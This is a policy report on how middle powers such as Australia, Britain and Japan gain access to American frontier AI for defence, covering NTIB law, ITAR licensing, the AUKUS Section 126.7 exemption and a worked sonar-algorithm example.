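# Allied defence technology cooperation on frontier AI and the role of middle powers

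## What defence technology cooperation on AI involves, and who the middle powers are

Defence technology cooperation is the sharing of military equipment, technical knowledge and research between governments, usually allies. Governments share these through export licences, joint projects, laws on the defence industry and agreements about who may see what. Most of these arrangements date from a time when allies shared radars, engines and technical drawings. They were designed for cases where a government licenses an object, which then crosses a border and is held by the buyer.

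Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, fits that assumption badly. A few American companies own the leading models, and most customers use them over a network while the models stay on computers the supplier controls. The supplier can end the service within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled two of its Claude models for every customer on 12 June 2026 because of a US order barring access by foreign nationals.

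Defence cooperation on AI matters most to middle powers, states such as Australia, Britain and Japan that have significant influence but cannot match the United States or China on their own. They want frontier models for defence but mostly cannot build them, so they depend on terms set by the US government and a few companies.

### Frontier models and narrow military algorithms

The Australian-based United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* describes frontier models as large-scale models with cutting-edge performance across a range of tasks. For defence, the range matters most. According to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*, the US Defense Department was using Claude in early 2026 for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning, and cyber operations. Removing Claude from its systems would probably have taken at least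 three months, because operators would have had to reconfigure their input data and check that a replacement behaved as the military expected.

Most allied military AI work so far has involved algorithms much narrower than frontier models, typically built for one job, such as picking a submarine out of sonar data or recognising a vehicle in an image. A defence ministry or its contractor trains the algorithm on military recordings, it can often run on a computer aboard the aircraft or ship, and the contract specifies who owns it. Such algorithms are similar enough to hardware that the older cooperation arrangements still work for them. Frontier model developers, by contrast, sell mainly to civilians, release a new version every few months, and spend far more than a defence laboratory would on a single algorithm. The United States Studies Centre cites a forecast that training one frontier model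 will cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027.

The line between the two is not sharp. Sofi (2026) argues in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* that allied defence AI will need foundation models (large models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses) to process sonar data and recommend weapons, and that training them takes supercomputers that only a handful of facilities have. The piece gives no example of such a model in service, so the need for them is better read as a forecast. A contractor can also build a military application on a commercial frontier model, in which case the application stops working if the model does.

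### What governments can share

"Sharing AI" can mean at least six things, including sharing model weights and giving remote access. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. Remote access means using a model that stays on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can switch it off.

| What the partner receives | Who controls it afterwards | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
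|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The recipient, who can copy and adapt them | Not in practice. A licence can forbid further use, but it cannot erase a copy |
| Remote access | The supplier, and the government with legal power over the supplier | Yes, at once |
| A finished military application | The recipient operates it; the supplier often keeps the source code and the upgrades | Usually only by stopping support, unless the application relies on a remote model |
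| Training data | Whoever stores the data and trains on it | Future deliveries only. A model keeps what it has already learned |
| Computing power | The owner of the data centre | Yes, though the partner keeps any model it has already taken away |
| Test results | The recipient | No, but the supplier can refuse access for the next test |

A third arrangement, between holding the weights and having remote access, is for the supplier to install a copy of its model inside the customer's secure network. The US Defense Department works this way. Claude was the first model it brought into its classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). After the department and Anthropic, which makes Claude, fell out over autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, they disputed in court who controls such a copy, and each had an obvious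 interest in its answer. In a filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the department said Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour during operations. Anthropic told an appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is running on those networks, according to AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026).

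An ally negotiating for a hosted copy should probably take the department's worry seriously, since it would have less hold over the company than the department does. The practical questions are who installs updates, whether the system can run without an outside connection, and what happens if the supplier declines to replace a year-old copy. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, which recommends local deployment to Britain as protection against a "foreign kill switch". Local deployment does protect against sudden loss, but it requires an American company to let its weights leave its own computers and the US government to allow it.

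Training data moves in the other direction, from the ally to whoever has the computers. Sofi's examples are sonar signatures from Australian naval vessels and data from British quantum sensors. Sofi proposes that the contributing country should keep control of models trained on such data, with technical safeguards to stop the United States from using them unilaterally, but concedes that Australians have reason to ask whether their data would still be theirs once American computers had processed it. There is no procedure for recalling a sonar signature once a model has been trained on it, so a government has to settle the terms before it shares the data.

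The imbalance is easiest to measure in computing power. Sofi estimates that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The Genesis Mission, a US programme that opens federal supercomputers to AI research, signed agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025, all of them American. The executive order behind it mentions collaboration with international partners only "to the extent appropriate". Britain is planning a large supercomputer of its own for 2027. Australia expects a Top Secret cloud the same year, but Amazon Web Services is building it, so Australia will have a facility for its own use but still depend on an American supplier.

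Test results are the least sensitive item on the list, and allies already contribute them. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch. But testers need access to the model, and Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* says the June cut-off reportedly affected the institute too. Companies and testers also have not agreed how much access is enough. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the European Union's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it.

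### Laws, treaties and promises

The arrangements that now have to carry all this differ in legal standing, which affects who can change them and how quickly.

- The National Technology and Industrial Base (NTIB) is US law. It counts Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand as part of the American defence industrial base.
- The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are US law and require a licence to export military items, technical data and services. Their Section 126.7 exemption lets approved users in Australia, Britain and the United States trade most defence items without one.
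- The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), also US law, cover items with both civilian and military uses.
- AUKUS is a partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. A treaty supports its submarine programme. Pillar II, the part that develops other advanced military technology, is mainly a political promise, and its trials of shared algorithms still depend on each country's export law.
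- NATO rests on a treaty, although its members run many of its technology programmes by political agreement. The European Union's defence funds are EU law, with conditions for outside countries.
- Access agreements with AI companies are contracts, memoranda or simply invitations. Under Project Glasswing, for instance, Anthropic chooses which organisations may use its restricted Mythos model, subject to what the US government allows.
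- Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, is a political promise. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counted 24 signatories in September.
- REAIM, the series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands began in 2023, produces political declarations.

The ITAR and the EAR, which control what may leave the United States, are American domestic law, so the US government can amend an exemption in them by itself. An ally that relies on the exemption can lobby, but it lacks the say that a treaty partner normally has before terms change.

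### Who the middle powers are

Mark Carney (2026), Canada's prime minister, brought the term "middle powers" back into common use in January with a speech at Davos calling on them to work together. There is no agreed list of middle powers. Here, the term means states with real economic, technical or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China on their own.

The main rival definition is based on conduct. Higgott (2026) recounts how he, Andrew Cooper and Kim Nossal defined middle powers by what they did and how they did it. These states worked through international institutions, built coalitions around particular issues and sought outcomes that benefited everyone. Higgott now considers the "good international citizen" an overstated and outdated model, and describes today's middle powers as pragmatic states that hedge between the great powers issue by issue. Robertson and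 Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, go further, arguing that the concept should be treated as historical because it assumes a multilateral approach and good conduct, which no longer match how these states act.

The positional definition is more useful for access to frontier AI, because a supplier's decision to cut off foreign users affects a country regardless of its record in the United Nations. Writers on AI mostly use it too. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) applies the term to countries that cannot compete with the two leaders in the AI race but still aim to influence how AI develops. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) applies it to nations that have significant institutional and industrial capacity but cannot develop frontier AI. That definition can include countries that build respectable models below the frontier.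 South Korea, for example, had eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China, according to Brookings, which cites South Korea's science ministry.

This report focuses on Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It also covers France, Germany and other European states where a programme includes them. Britain and France are nuclear powers, and older rankings call them great powers, but neither can match the two leaders in AI. Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also large enough to count as middle powers, but they are less relevant here because they are outside most of the defence arrangements listed above.

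### The case for sharing and the case for withholding

The most obvious reason for allies to share AI is the scale of investment it requires. Brookings cites an estimate that private US investment in AI reached almost $286 billion in 2025, and expects five US companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The United States Studies Centre notes that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have all put billions into domestic AI without producing a model that matches the leading American or Chinese ones. Sofi adds that when Washington makes an ally develop a model separately, the partnership pays for the same work twice.

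Allied forces also need interoperability, the ability to exchange data and work together. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) warns that states seeking self-reliance may end up with incompatible "sovereign" technology stacks. If two headquarters planned a joint operation on systems that could not read each other's data, their staff would have to convert it by hand.

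The argument from common threats is strongest in cyber defence, where attackers also benefit from progress in AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British government figures from March 2026 on how the leading publicly available models performed in a mock break-in to a corporate network. The models made almost no progress at first, but eighteen months later they could complete over half of the stages, at about £65 an attempt. An ally that gets defensive tools late is exposed in the meantime, and its networks connect to those of its partners. Australia waited two months for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Woodward and Rogoyski also caution that the campaigns on record exploited unpatched systems and default passwords, and that a country of limited means gets more protection per pound from basic security than from training an advanced model.

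Sharing a model's weights also increases the risk that they will be stolen. A thief who copies them has the whole model for good, and each additional government or contractor that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. Remote access removes most of that risk, but users can still misuse the model. Anthropic says no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round its safeguards.

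A second reason to withhold AI systems from allies is to keep an advantage, and this reason is stronger the further ahead the leader is. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, call the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". Where progress is fast and the premium is large, they expect the United States to have the motive and the means to restrict access. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by less than a year. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, the United States gains some months by refusing an ally access but loses that ally's trust. Those months may still matter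 a good deal in cyber operations, where a new model can find flaws that its predecessor missed.

Washington also has commercial and political reasons to avoid either extreme. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts broad access below the frontier and selective access at the top, because worldwide sales sustain the scale and influence of American firms. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes frontier models and chips as new instruments of American influence. They give Washington that influence only while allies have access they could lose.

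A country that relies on an ally for frontier AI has its own reason to hold back, because it becomes dependent on the supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation, where the possibility of the United States denying the GPS signal was enough for Europe to pay for Galileo. A frontier model is much harder to duplicate than a satellite constellation, so the likelier fallback is an open-weight model, and many of the best are Chinese. The United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If it asked allies to do the same, they note, one government would control both a country's main supply and its fallback.

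## The shared industrial base in United States law

The NTIB gives allied companies a strong formal position, because US law counts their work as part of America's own defence industrial base. In practice, it is mainly a framework for American planning, with a few purchasing preferences, nearly all for physical goods.

### What the statute covers

The U.S. Code's *Defense Industrial Base Generally* defines the national technology and industrial base (NTIB) as the people and organisations engaged in "research, development, production, integration, services, or information technology activities" in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Congress added integration, services and information technology in 2011. The definition depends on where the work is done, regardless of who owns the company, so it includes a model developer in Toronto and an American developer's London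 office.

Most of the law surrounding the definition sets out what the US defence secretary must plan for, and meeting the definition does not entitle a company to anything. The U.S. Code's *National security strategy for national technology and industrial base* requires the secretary to write a strategy that meets eleven objectives, none of which obliges the United States to supply an ally. One objective is to provide for the development, production and integration of information technology within the NTIB, and another is to maintain research that keeps American forces technologically ahead. The secretary must also rely on commercial industry as far as practicable.

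The strategy goes to Congress in a report due by 1 March of each odd-numbered year, next in 2027. The report must include a map of the industrial base and a ranked list of its gaps and vulnerabilities, with a timetable for addressing them. A shortage of secure computing power for AI would fit on that list.

The council in charge is also American. Under the U.S. Code's *National Defense Technology and Industrial Base Council*, the defence secretary chairs it, and its other members are the secretaries of energy, commerce and labour and anyone else the president appoints. It coordinates US agencies and advises on policy. Since 2021 its remit has included advice on working with officials from the other member countries, but those officials have no seats on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that there is no public governing body in which all the member countries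 sit.

The United States Studies Centre's Australian perspective on the NTIB reports, from informal sources, that the council seldom meets. The centre's American perspective describes periodic, low-level meetings between the countries' officials on less sensitive matters. In 2018 the four member countries at the time signed a statement of principles and began some pilot projects. Half of the projects, including one on aligning export controls, disbanded after minimal progress. The NTIB offers no formal place for an ally to object to an American restriction on a model, so the ally has to raise its objection through ordinary diplomacy.

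American planners have not always used the NTIB. In 2018 the first Trump administration introduced a "National Security Industrial Base", defined in much the same way but limited to the United States. According to the United States Studies Centre, this remained the main planning concept under President Biden, although it has no basis in law.

### How the membership grew

Congress created the National Technology and Industrial Base (NTIB) in October 1992, with Canada as the only foreign member. American and Canadian manufacturers had worked together since the Second World War, and Congress wanted to preserve those links while both countries cut defence spending after the Cold War. The Australian perspective mentions a licensing dispute over Canadian artillery rounds during the Gulf War, which Congress cited as an example of paperwork blocking wartime supplies.

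Australia and Britain joined the industrial base through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2017, which became law in December 2016. One reason was that more of the world's research was happening outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service puts the US share of global research and development spending at about 69 per cent in 1960 and 30 per cent in 2022. American spending grew over that period, but other countries' spending grew faster. The Senate Armed Services Committee was also concerned that universities and commercial companies were moving research abroad to avoid US export controls.

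Senator John McCain, who sponsored the expansion, also had a tactical reason for it. According to the United States Studies Centre, he no longer had the votes to stop protectionist bills. But even firm protectionists were reluctant to shut out America's closest allies, and a legal category containing those allies made it easier to negotiate exemptions for them. The tactic generally worked until McCain died in 2018.

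The 2023 act then added New Zealand, giving the NTIB the same members as the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group. Congress was trying to push the State Department to reform export controls. The United States shares top-secret intelligence fairly freely with the other four countries but restricts even unclassified technology, and putting all five in the NTIB drew attention to the contrast.

Israel may be the next country added to the NTIB. The 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025 according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), ordered a study of whether to add it. JINSA (2025), an American group that advocates closer military ties with Israel, says the act gave the Defense Department 90 days to set up a US-Israel working group to look for opportunities for industrial integration and assess whether adding Israel is feasible. The deadline for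 setting up the group was in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's primer, updated in June, mentions the study but no findings.

The same act includes a separate initiative to strengthen cooperation between the defence industries of the United States and its Indo-Pacific partners, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Revitalizing the Defense Industrial Base*. Japan and South Korea could benefit from it without joining the NTIB.

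The 2027 act was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each published a version and still had differences to settle. Both chambers' summer bills had proposed a US-Israel defence technology initiative that could include AI, and the Senate bill also called for a plan for an industrial partnership with Israel. According to JINSA, these provisions would deepen cooperation with Israel without making it an NTIB member. NTIB membership has not changed since the 2023 act.

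### What membership provides

The Congressional Research Service lists the main statutory benefits. Most are limits on where the US Defense Department may buy particular goods.

| Subject | What the law provides | Use to an AI firm |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional ammunition | The department can limit purchases to NTIB sources, and must do so in a national emergency or industrial mobilisation | None |
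| Fire-resistant rayon for uniforms | The department may buy elsewhere only if NTIB sources do not have the fibre | None |
| Buses, satellite star trackers and some naval components | Only NTIB manufacturers may supply them, unless the defence secretary waives the rule | Indirect, if the firm's software runs inside one of these products |
| Security rules for contractors | Some NTIB firms may be exempt from certain industrial-security prohibitions, and from needing a "national interest determination" before winning a sensitive contract | Real, for a foreign-owned firm seeking classified work |

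The security relief matters most for AI. A national interest determination is a formal finding that it serves American interests to give a foreign-owned contractor access to especially sensitive information. A British AI company with a US subsidiary could save time by not needing one, though it would still have to meet the other requirements for classified work. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going further for AUKUS, with a plan to remove unnecessary procedures from the industrial security manual.

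The purchasing preferences are of little use to software companies, partly because the Defense Department's procurement rules define the NTIB more narrowly than the statute does. For these preferences, the rules' *Definitions* count only organisations engaged in "production activities" in the five countries, which leaves out research, services and information technology. Widening the definition would achieve little by itself, because the preferences would still cover only buses and naval parts.

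Even makers of physical goods have trouble using their NTIB status. According to the United States Studies Centre, Congress spread the eligibility clauses across more than 100 sourcing laws for particular items. The wording differs in each, and only some mention the NTIB. Out of caution, American contracting officers often treat an Australian product as foreign unless the law for that item clearly covers it. But the centre gives examples of Australian companies that have benefited from NTIB status, including two hardware sellers, one of which won a hypersonic-test contract and the other a US$12.5 million deal for military boats.

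Its software example is less encouraging. Saber Astronautics, a Sydney start-up, supplied US Space Command with software for managing space traffic. It needed an agreement under the ITAR to send source code updates, and negotiating that agreement took 11 months. The company now maintains separate American and Australian versions of its code, which makes security patching harder. Such a delay would be worse for a frontier model developer, which could release several new models while waiting for approval of one.

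### Domestic-sourcing laws

Other American laws hinder integration by favouring domestic suppliers. The best known is the Buy American Act, which gives preference to goods with enough American content. The Biden administration raised the required share from 55 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent in 2024, and scheduled a rise to 75 per cent in 2029. Congress wrote the 75 per cent figure into the 2024 defence act but exempted allies that have reciprocal defence procurement agreements with the United States. The exemption depends on those separate agreements, not on NTIB membership.

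The Congressional Research Service also names as obstacles the Byrnes-Tollefson Amendment, which restricts the building of US naval vessels in foreign shipyards, and contracts reserved for small American businesses. The shipyard restriction does not affect a company selling access to an AI model, and content thresholds would mostly affect it if it sold the model inside a drone or vehicle. The small-business rules are a more direct obstacle, since many defence AI companies are start-ups. A foreign firm can team up with a small American one, but this is harder because the NTIB countries set different size limits for small businesses.

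These laws have support in both parties. The United States Studies Centre expects tariffs to raise the cost of defence goods with parts from several countries, and says the second Trump administration has yet to describe a role for allies in its industrial strategy beyond buying American weapons.

### The case for a test bed

Reformers think the NTIB could do much more. Greenwalt (2019) makes the fullest early case in *Leveraging the National Technology Industrial Base to Address Great-Power Competition*, which offers 22 options for legislation. Greenwalt argues that commercial companies now lead in many technologies that matter to defence, and that American rules deter them from working with the US military. The main example is "ITAR taint". If a company uses controlled American knowledge at the research stage, US export law continues to apply to the resulting product wherever it goes. Allied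 and commercial firms respond by excluding American technology and people from their projects.

The proposed remedy is to test looser rules among the closest allies first. A governing body of senior officials would align the members' rules on technology transfer, investment and security. Goods, research and ideas would move much more freely within a "trusted community" of approved companies. Reforms that worked could then extend, country by country, to other allies that have both a reciprocal procurement agreement and a security-of-supply agreement with the United States. The same methods could help the Defense Department work with Silicon Valley, because commercial technology companies face many of the same barriers as allied companies.

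The United States Studies Centre makes much the same argument, adding that if Washington cannot cooperate with its most trusted allies, it has little hope of doing so with Japan, South Korea, France or Germany. The Congressional Research Service reports that closer work with innovative economies outside the NTIB, such as South Korea and Germany, could increase American access to technology. It cites a 2024 study of cooperation with allies by the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US Defense Department.

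Research spending is a weaker argument for allied cooperation on frontier AI than it looks. The United States may account for only 30 per cent of the world's research and development, but it has most of the leading models and most of the world's AI computing capacity. Allies have more to offer in sonar data, specialised applications and testing than in building general-purpose models. Washington would find a test bed that combined these contributions with American models more attractive than one that mainly gave allies access to the models.

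The reformers' proposed rules would also need to change for AI. The centre's American perspective suggests letting unclassified defence goods and knowledge move freely among approved organisations, and classifying anything too sensitive for that. This could work for a missile component, but a frontier model can be both highly sensitive and on sale to the public, and classifying it would destroy its commercial market. The Australian perspective proposes a "sandbox" in which prototypes cross borders first and officials check compliance afterwards. That seems reasonable for remote access but much riskier for model weights, because the weights would already be abroad by the time a check failed.

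The Congressional Research Service is more cautious about enlargement than the reformers. It warns that a larger membership could make joint activities and policies harder to coordinate and may bring unforeseen security risks. Successfully adding a country may also depend on the existing members agreeing. The concern about coordination is persuasive because five countries have not managed to set up a governing body. There is also a precedent for the security concern, since the United States cut back Canada's ITAR exemption in the early 2000s after cases in which technology inadvertently reached Iran.

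Neither caution is a strong objection to a test bed among the five current countries, particularly one that began with remote access and shared testing. But they suggest waiting to share model weights, and showing that the arrangement works before inviting other countries.

### What an allied AI firm would need

Congress would have to add several provisions to the law before membership made a practical difference to an AI company in Sydney or Toronto.

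- A purchasing preference that names AI models, software or computing services. The current list of protected goods has no equivalent.
- Recognition of work done in allied countries. The statute has a category of "eligible firm", but a company qualifies only if it does a significant share of its research, manufacturing or similar work in the United States. Congress could count work done anywhere in the NTIB.
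- An export exemption that comes with membership and treats remote access and weights separately. At present Canada has its own ITAR exemption, Australia and Britain have the Section 126.7 exemption, and New Zealand has neither.
- A duty to consult members before restricting a model that their companies or armed forces rely on. The NTIB gave allied users no such protection in the June 2026 cut-off.

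The consultation duty would probably be the easiest to accept, since Washington would still make the final decision. An export exemption would be worth more to most companies, but Congress has found it easier to add countries to the NTIB than to grant them an exemption. Australia joined the NTIB in 2016 but did not get a broad exemption until 2024, through AUKUS.

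## Licence-free defence trade between Australia, Britain and the United States

The Section 126.7 exemption took effect on 1 September 2024 and frees most defence trade between approved users in the three countries from ITAR licensing. It covers much military AI but excludes software that finds submarines by sound, an obvious subject for the three navies to work on together.

### How the ITAR normally works

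The ITAR apply to everything on the US Munitions List, which sorts military items into 21 categories. To export a listed item, a company normally applies to the State Department for a licence. For a continuing project, such as joint development, it applies for a technical assistance agreement that sets out what the partners may exchange. Only American applicants can get an export licence, but a foreign company that already holds an American item can ask for permission to pass it on.

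Under the ITAR, sending a file of controlled information abroad is an export, and so is showing that information to a foreign engineer in California. The rules treat "technical data" as a military item in its own right. The term covers the information needed to design, make, operate or repair a military item, and software directly related to the item. The source code of a sonar algorithm is therefore technical data, and a model's weights probably are too once a developer has trained it for a listed weapon or sensor. Properly encrypted data is an exception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access Information* (2022), a person who can reach the data only in encrypted form has not received an export.

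US export controls also cover advice. *Defense service*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), defines a defence service as helping foreign persons to design, develop, test, repair or use a military item, including by training them, whether in the United States or abroad. An American engineer may therefore need approval to explain to an Australian team how to reduce a sonar's false alarms, even without sending any code. The State Department reasons that American expertise alone can strengthen a foreign military, so it wants a say in where that expertise goes.

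American restrictions still apply to controlled content after a foreign company builds it into something else. Exporters call this the see-through rule, because officials look through the product to the controlled parts inside. If an Australian drone contains one ITAR-controlled module, its maker needs American permission to sell the drone to Japan. Products made with American technical data also need permission, hence the "ITAR taint" that Greenwalt described.

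Under the exemption, a product that contains an ITAR-controlled item is still subject to the ITAR. According to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), the interim rule that created the exemption, officials refused requests to waive this "see-through rule" because the reasons for controlling an item do not change when someone installs it in another product. The exemption can also bring additional products under the ITAR. Some Americans who work for foreign companies hold a separate, narrower authorisation to give limited advice without bringing the resulting product under the ITAR, but the same advice given under the exemption, Section 126.7, does bring it under the ITAR.

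### The conditions of the exemption

The eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, as in force in June 2026, requires every activity to be directed to, or take place within, the physical territory of the three countries. A server in Sydney meets this requirement, but a warship on the high seas does not. During the rule-making, companies asked the State Department to include international waters for AUKUS tests, and the department replied that it needed more time to consider such a large change.

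Everyone involved must also qualify. American companies qualify if they are registered with the State Department and eligible for licences. National government departments in all three countries qualify automatically. An Australian or British company must become an authorised user by signing compliance terms and passing checks by its own government and the State Department. Anyone else with access to the controlled item must qualify too, including subcontractors and many freight forwarders. If even one participant is unapproved, the exemption does not apply to any of the transaction. In an AI project, that participant could be a data-labelling contractor or a cloud company whose staff can read the files.

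A licence-free transfer must be worth less than the amount that requires the US government to notify Congress, and it cannot involve making significant military equipment abroad. The value limit also applies to data and technical conversations. The State Department lets exporters choose how to value transfers, which is awkward for software because an updated algorithm seldom has a market price.

Classified items are eligible for the exemption if all parties follow the relevant national security rules. The exemption does not replace other approvals, such as the National Security Agency's certification of American encryption devices.

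A related provision lets Australian and British citizens who hold a second nationality receive classified items without a separate licence. They must be an authorised user or work for one, have a clearance equivalent to the American "Secret" level or higher, and be either in one of the three countries or serving in one of their armed forces. The second nationality can be that of a country to which the United States refuses arms exports, and the provision also covers items on the Excluded Technology List. But someone who is neither an Australian nor a British citizen needs separate approval to see classified data, which can affect AI teams because they often recruit internationally.

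### What Australia and Britain changed

Congress ordered the exemption in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, provided that Australia and Britain had export controls comparable to American ones and offered the United States a similar exemption.

Before the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024, Australia's law mainly controlled what left the country. The act created offences for giving controlled technology to foreign persons inside Australia, passing on certain items previously exported from Australia, and providing some military services to foreigners without a permit. It also removed the permit requirement for most supplies to Britain and the United States. Britain issued an open general licence, which companies can use without applying for each transfer.

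Australian companies gained easier trade with two countries in exchange for stricter rules on dealings with many others. One commenter on the American rule supported the Australian act but expected it to increase compliance work for industry. Each government also keeps its own list of excluded technology. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final rule of 30 December 2025, acknowledges that the three lists will never match perfectly, because the national control lists behind them differ. A company in Adelaide that sends and receives code has to check two of the lists of excluded technology.

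### The final rule of December 2025

More than 700 Australian and British organisations had become authorised users by the time of the final rule. The rule clarified that national government departments do not have to be listed as authorised users.

The main addition is a second exemption, which covers support for the three countries' armed forces when they operate elsewhere. A contractor can now take certain items and data to a deployed unit without a new licence if the items first left the United States with approval. The contractor must have a contract with the forces and be embedded with or working alongside them. The exemption would let a British company take replacement software to a British unit on exercise in Norway. The provision does not mention defence services, so an American engineer advising that unit might still need separate approval. The Excluded Technology List also applies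 to this exemption.

The State Department left the list unchanged, declining every request to narrow or reword it. It has committed to reviewing the list annually for the first five years.

From September 2024 the department fast-tracked all licence applications for Australia and Britain, but it now does so only for exports that no exemption covers. The department said it made the change because enough companies had enrolled and become familiar with the exemption. The target for fast-tracked applications is 30 days for exports related to an agreement between governments and 45 days for others, with no deadline for applications that require notice to Congress. A company that could use the exemption but prefers the certainty of a licence has to wait in the ordinary queue.

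### What the excluded list means for AI

The Excluded Technology List consists mostly of sensors, weapons and vessels, along with "directly related" technical data and defence services. No entry mentions artificial intelligence, autonomy or training data, so a company has to identify the military item an algorithm belongs to before it can tell whether the algorithm is on the list. The entries below are the most likely to affect AI work. They are taken from the State Department's 2024 rule and the Munitions List as it appeared in the eCFR in July 2026.

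| What the entry excludes | Does it cover unclassified items? | AI work it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic systems that detect and track submarines, ships, torpedoes or mines | Yes | Sonar classifiers, their source code and advice on improving them |
| Certain radar, jamming and electronic surveillance equipment | No | Models that recognise or deceive enemy signals |
| Systems and software that analyse the electromagnetic spectrum for intelligence | No | Automated analysis of intercepted signals |
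| Most items covered by the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international agreement on missile exports | Yes | Guidance for missiles and autonomy for some larger drones |
| Anti-tamper features developed under a US Defense Department protection plan, before installation | Yes | Technology that protects a model if an enemy captures the drone carrying it |
| Design and manufacturing know-how for crewed submersible vessels | Yes | Models trained on submarine engineering data |
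| Category XXI, for military items that fit nowhere else on the Munitions List | Yes, unless the State Department designates the item as eligible | New kinds of military AI |

Category XXI, which covers military items that fit no other category, is the hardest to plan for. If officials place a new AI system in it, the system needs a licence unless they say otherwise in writing.

Other areas are more open than they look. The missile entry exempts certain flight-control and vehicle-management systems for drones. The list does not name non-acoustic submarine detection, software that lets underwater drones sense and engage targets together, or experimental electronics funded by the US Defense Department. An American and a British company could therefore work on teams of underwater drones without a licence, provided the project contained nothing that another entry excludes.

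The draft of May 2024 listed source code as a separate exclusion from licence-free trade. Five commenters objected that companies cannot develop or integrate systems together without sharing it, and that the draft was inconsistent with Canada's exemption. The State Department deleted that exclusion and another for night-vision source code. This helped AI companies considerably, but only where the item the code belongs to is eligible. Source code for an excluded sonar, for example, still needs a licence as technical data.

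It is less clear whether training data is controlled. One commenter asked whether information collected by excluded space equipment was itself under the ITAR. The department declined to give a general answer, but observed that data is not "directly related" to a sensor merely because the sensor collected it. By that reasoning, a military sonar's recording of whales and cargo ships might not be controlled, but a recording that revealed how far away the sonar could detect a submarine probably would be. A company would have to check its dataset for such recordings, which is difficult with thousands of hours of sound.

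The ITAR does not cover most general-purpose commercial models, which the Commerce Department controls under the EAR instead. If a company adapts one to run a listed weapon or sensor, the ITAR can cover both the adapted version and the company's help with the adaptation.

### A worked example

Suppose an Australian firm and an American firm want to improve an algorithm that detects submarines from underwater sound. The Australian firm is an authorised user, and the American firm is registered with the State Department. The work is unclassified, and the transfers are below the value limit. The algorithm processes sound below 20 kilohertz in real time from an array of underwater microphones.

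These details put the array in a Munitions List entry for acoustic systems that can detect a vessel and then track, locate or classify it. The entry applies to arrays that meet any one of three technical tests, one of which is operating below 20 kilohertz. Since low-frequency sounds carry furthest underwater, most long-range sonars would qualify. The excluded list covers the whole entry, including unclassified systems.

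| Step | Does it need a US licence or other approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Australian firm sends its own sea recordings to the American firm | No | This is an Australian export. Australian law and its excluded list apply |
| The American firm sends a general machine-learning library with no military features | Not under the ITAR | The library is not on the Munitions List, though the EAR may apply |
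| The American firm labels the submarine sounds and returns the recordings | Probably | Labelling helps to develop software for an excluded sonar |
| American engineers explain by video how to reduce false alarms | Yes | The advice is a defence service directly related to that sonar |
| The American firm sends improved source code or trained weights | Yes | Both are likely to be technical data for that sonar |
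| The firms develop a separate detector that uses magnetic sensors | No | The excluded list does not name non-acoustic detection |
| The firms write software to coordinate several underwater drones | No, if it contains no acoustic detection code | The list does not name cooperative underwater drones |
| The Australian firm sells the finished system to Japan | Yes | The system contains American technical data, and Japan is outside the exemption |

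One technical assistance agreement could cover the video calls, the labelling and the transfers of code. The firms would not have to apply for each update, provided they described the work broadly enough to allow for new versions. If they went beyond the agreed scope, the American firm would have to request an amendment.

An excluded item still needs a licence when it is built into a larger product, but the exemption remains available for the rest of the product. If the firms merged the magnetic detector, the drone software and the sonar classifier into one program, the sonar code would still need a licence. They would do better to keep that code in a separate repository that only people named in the agreement can open, although maintaining it separately would add to the cost.

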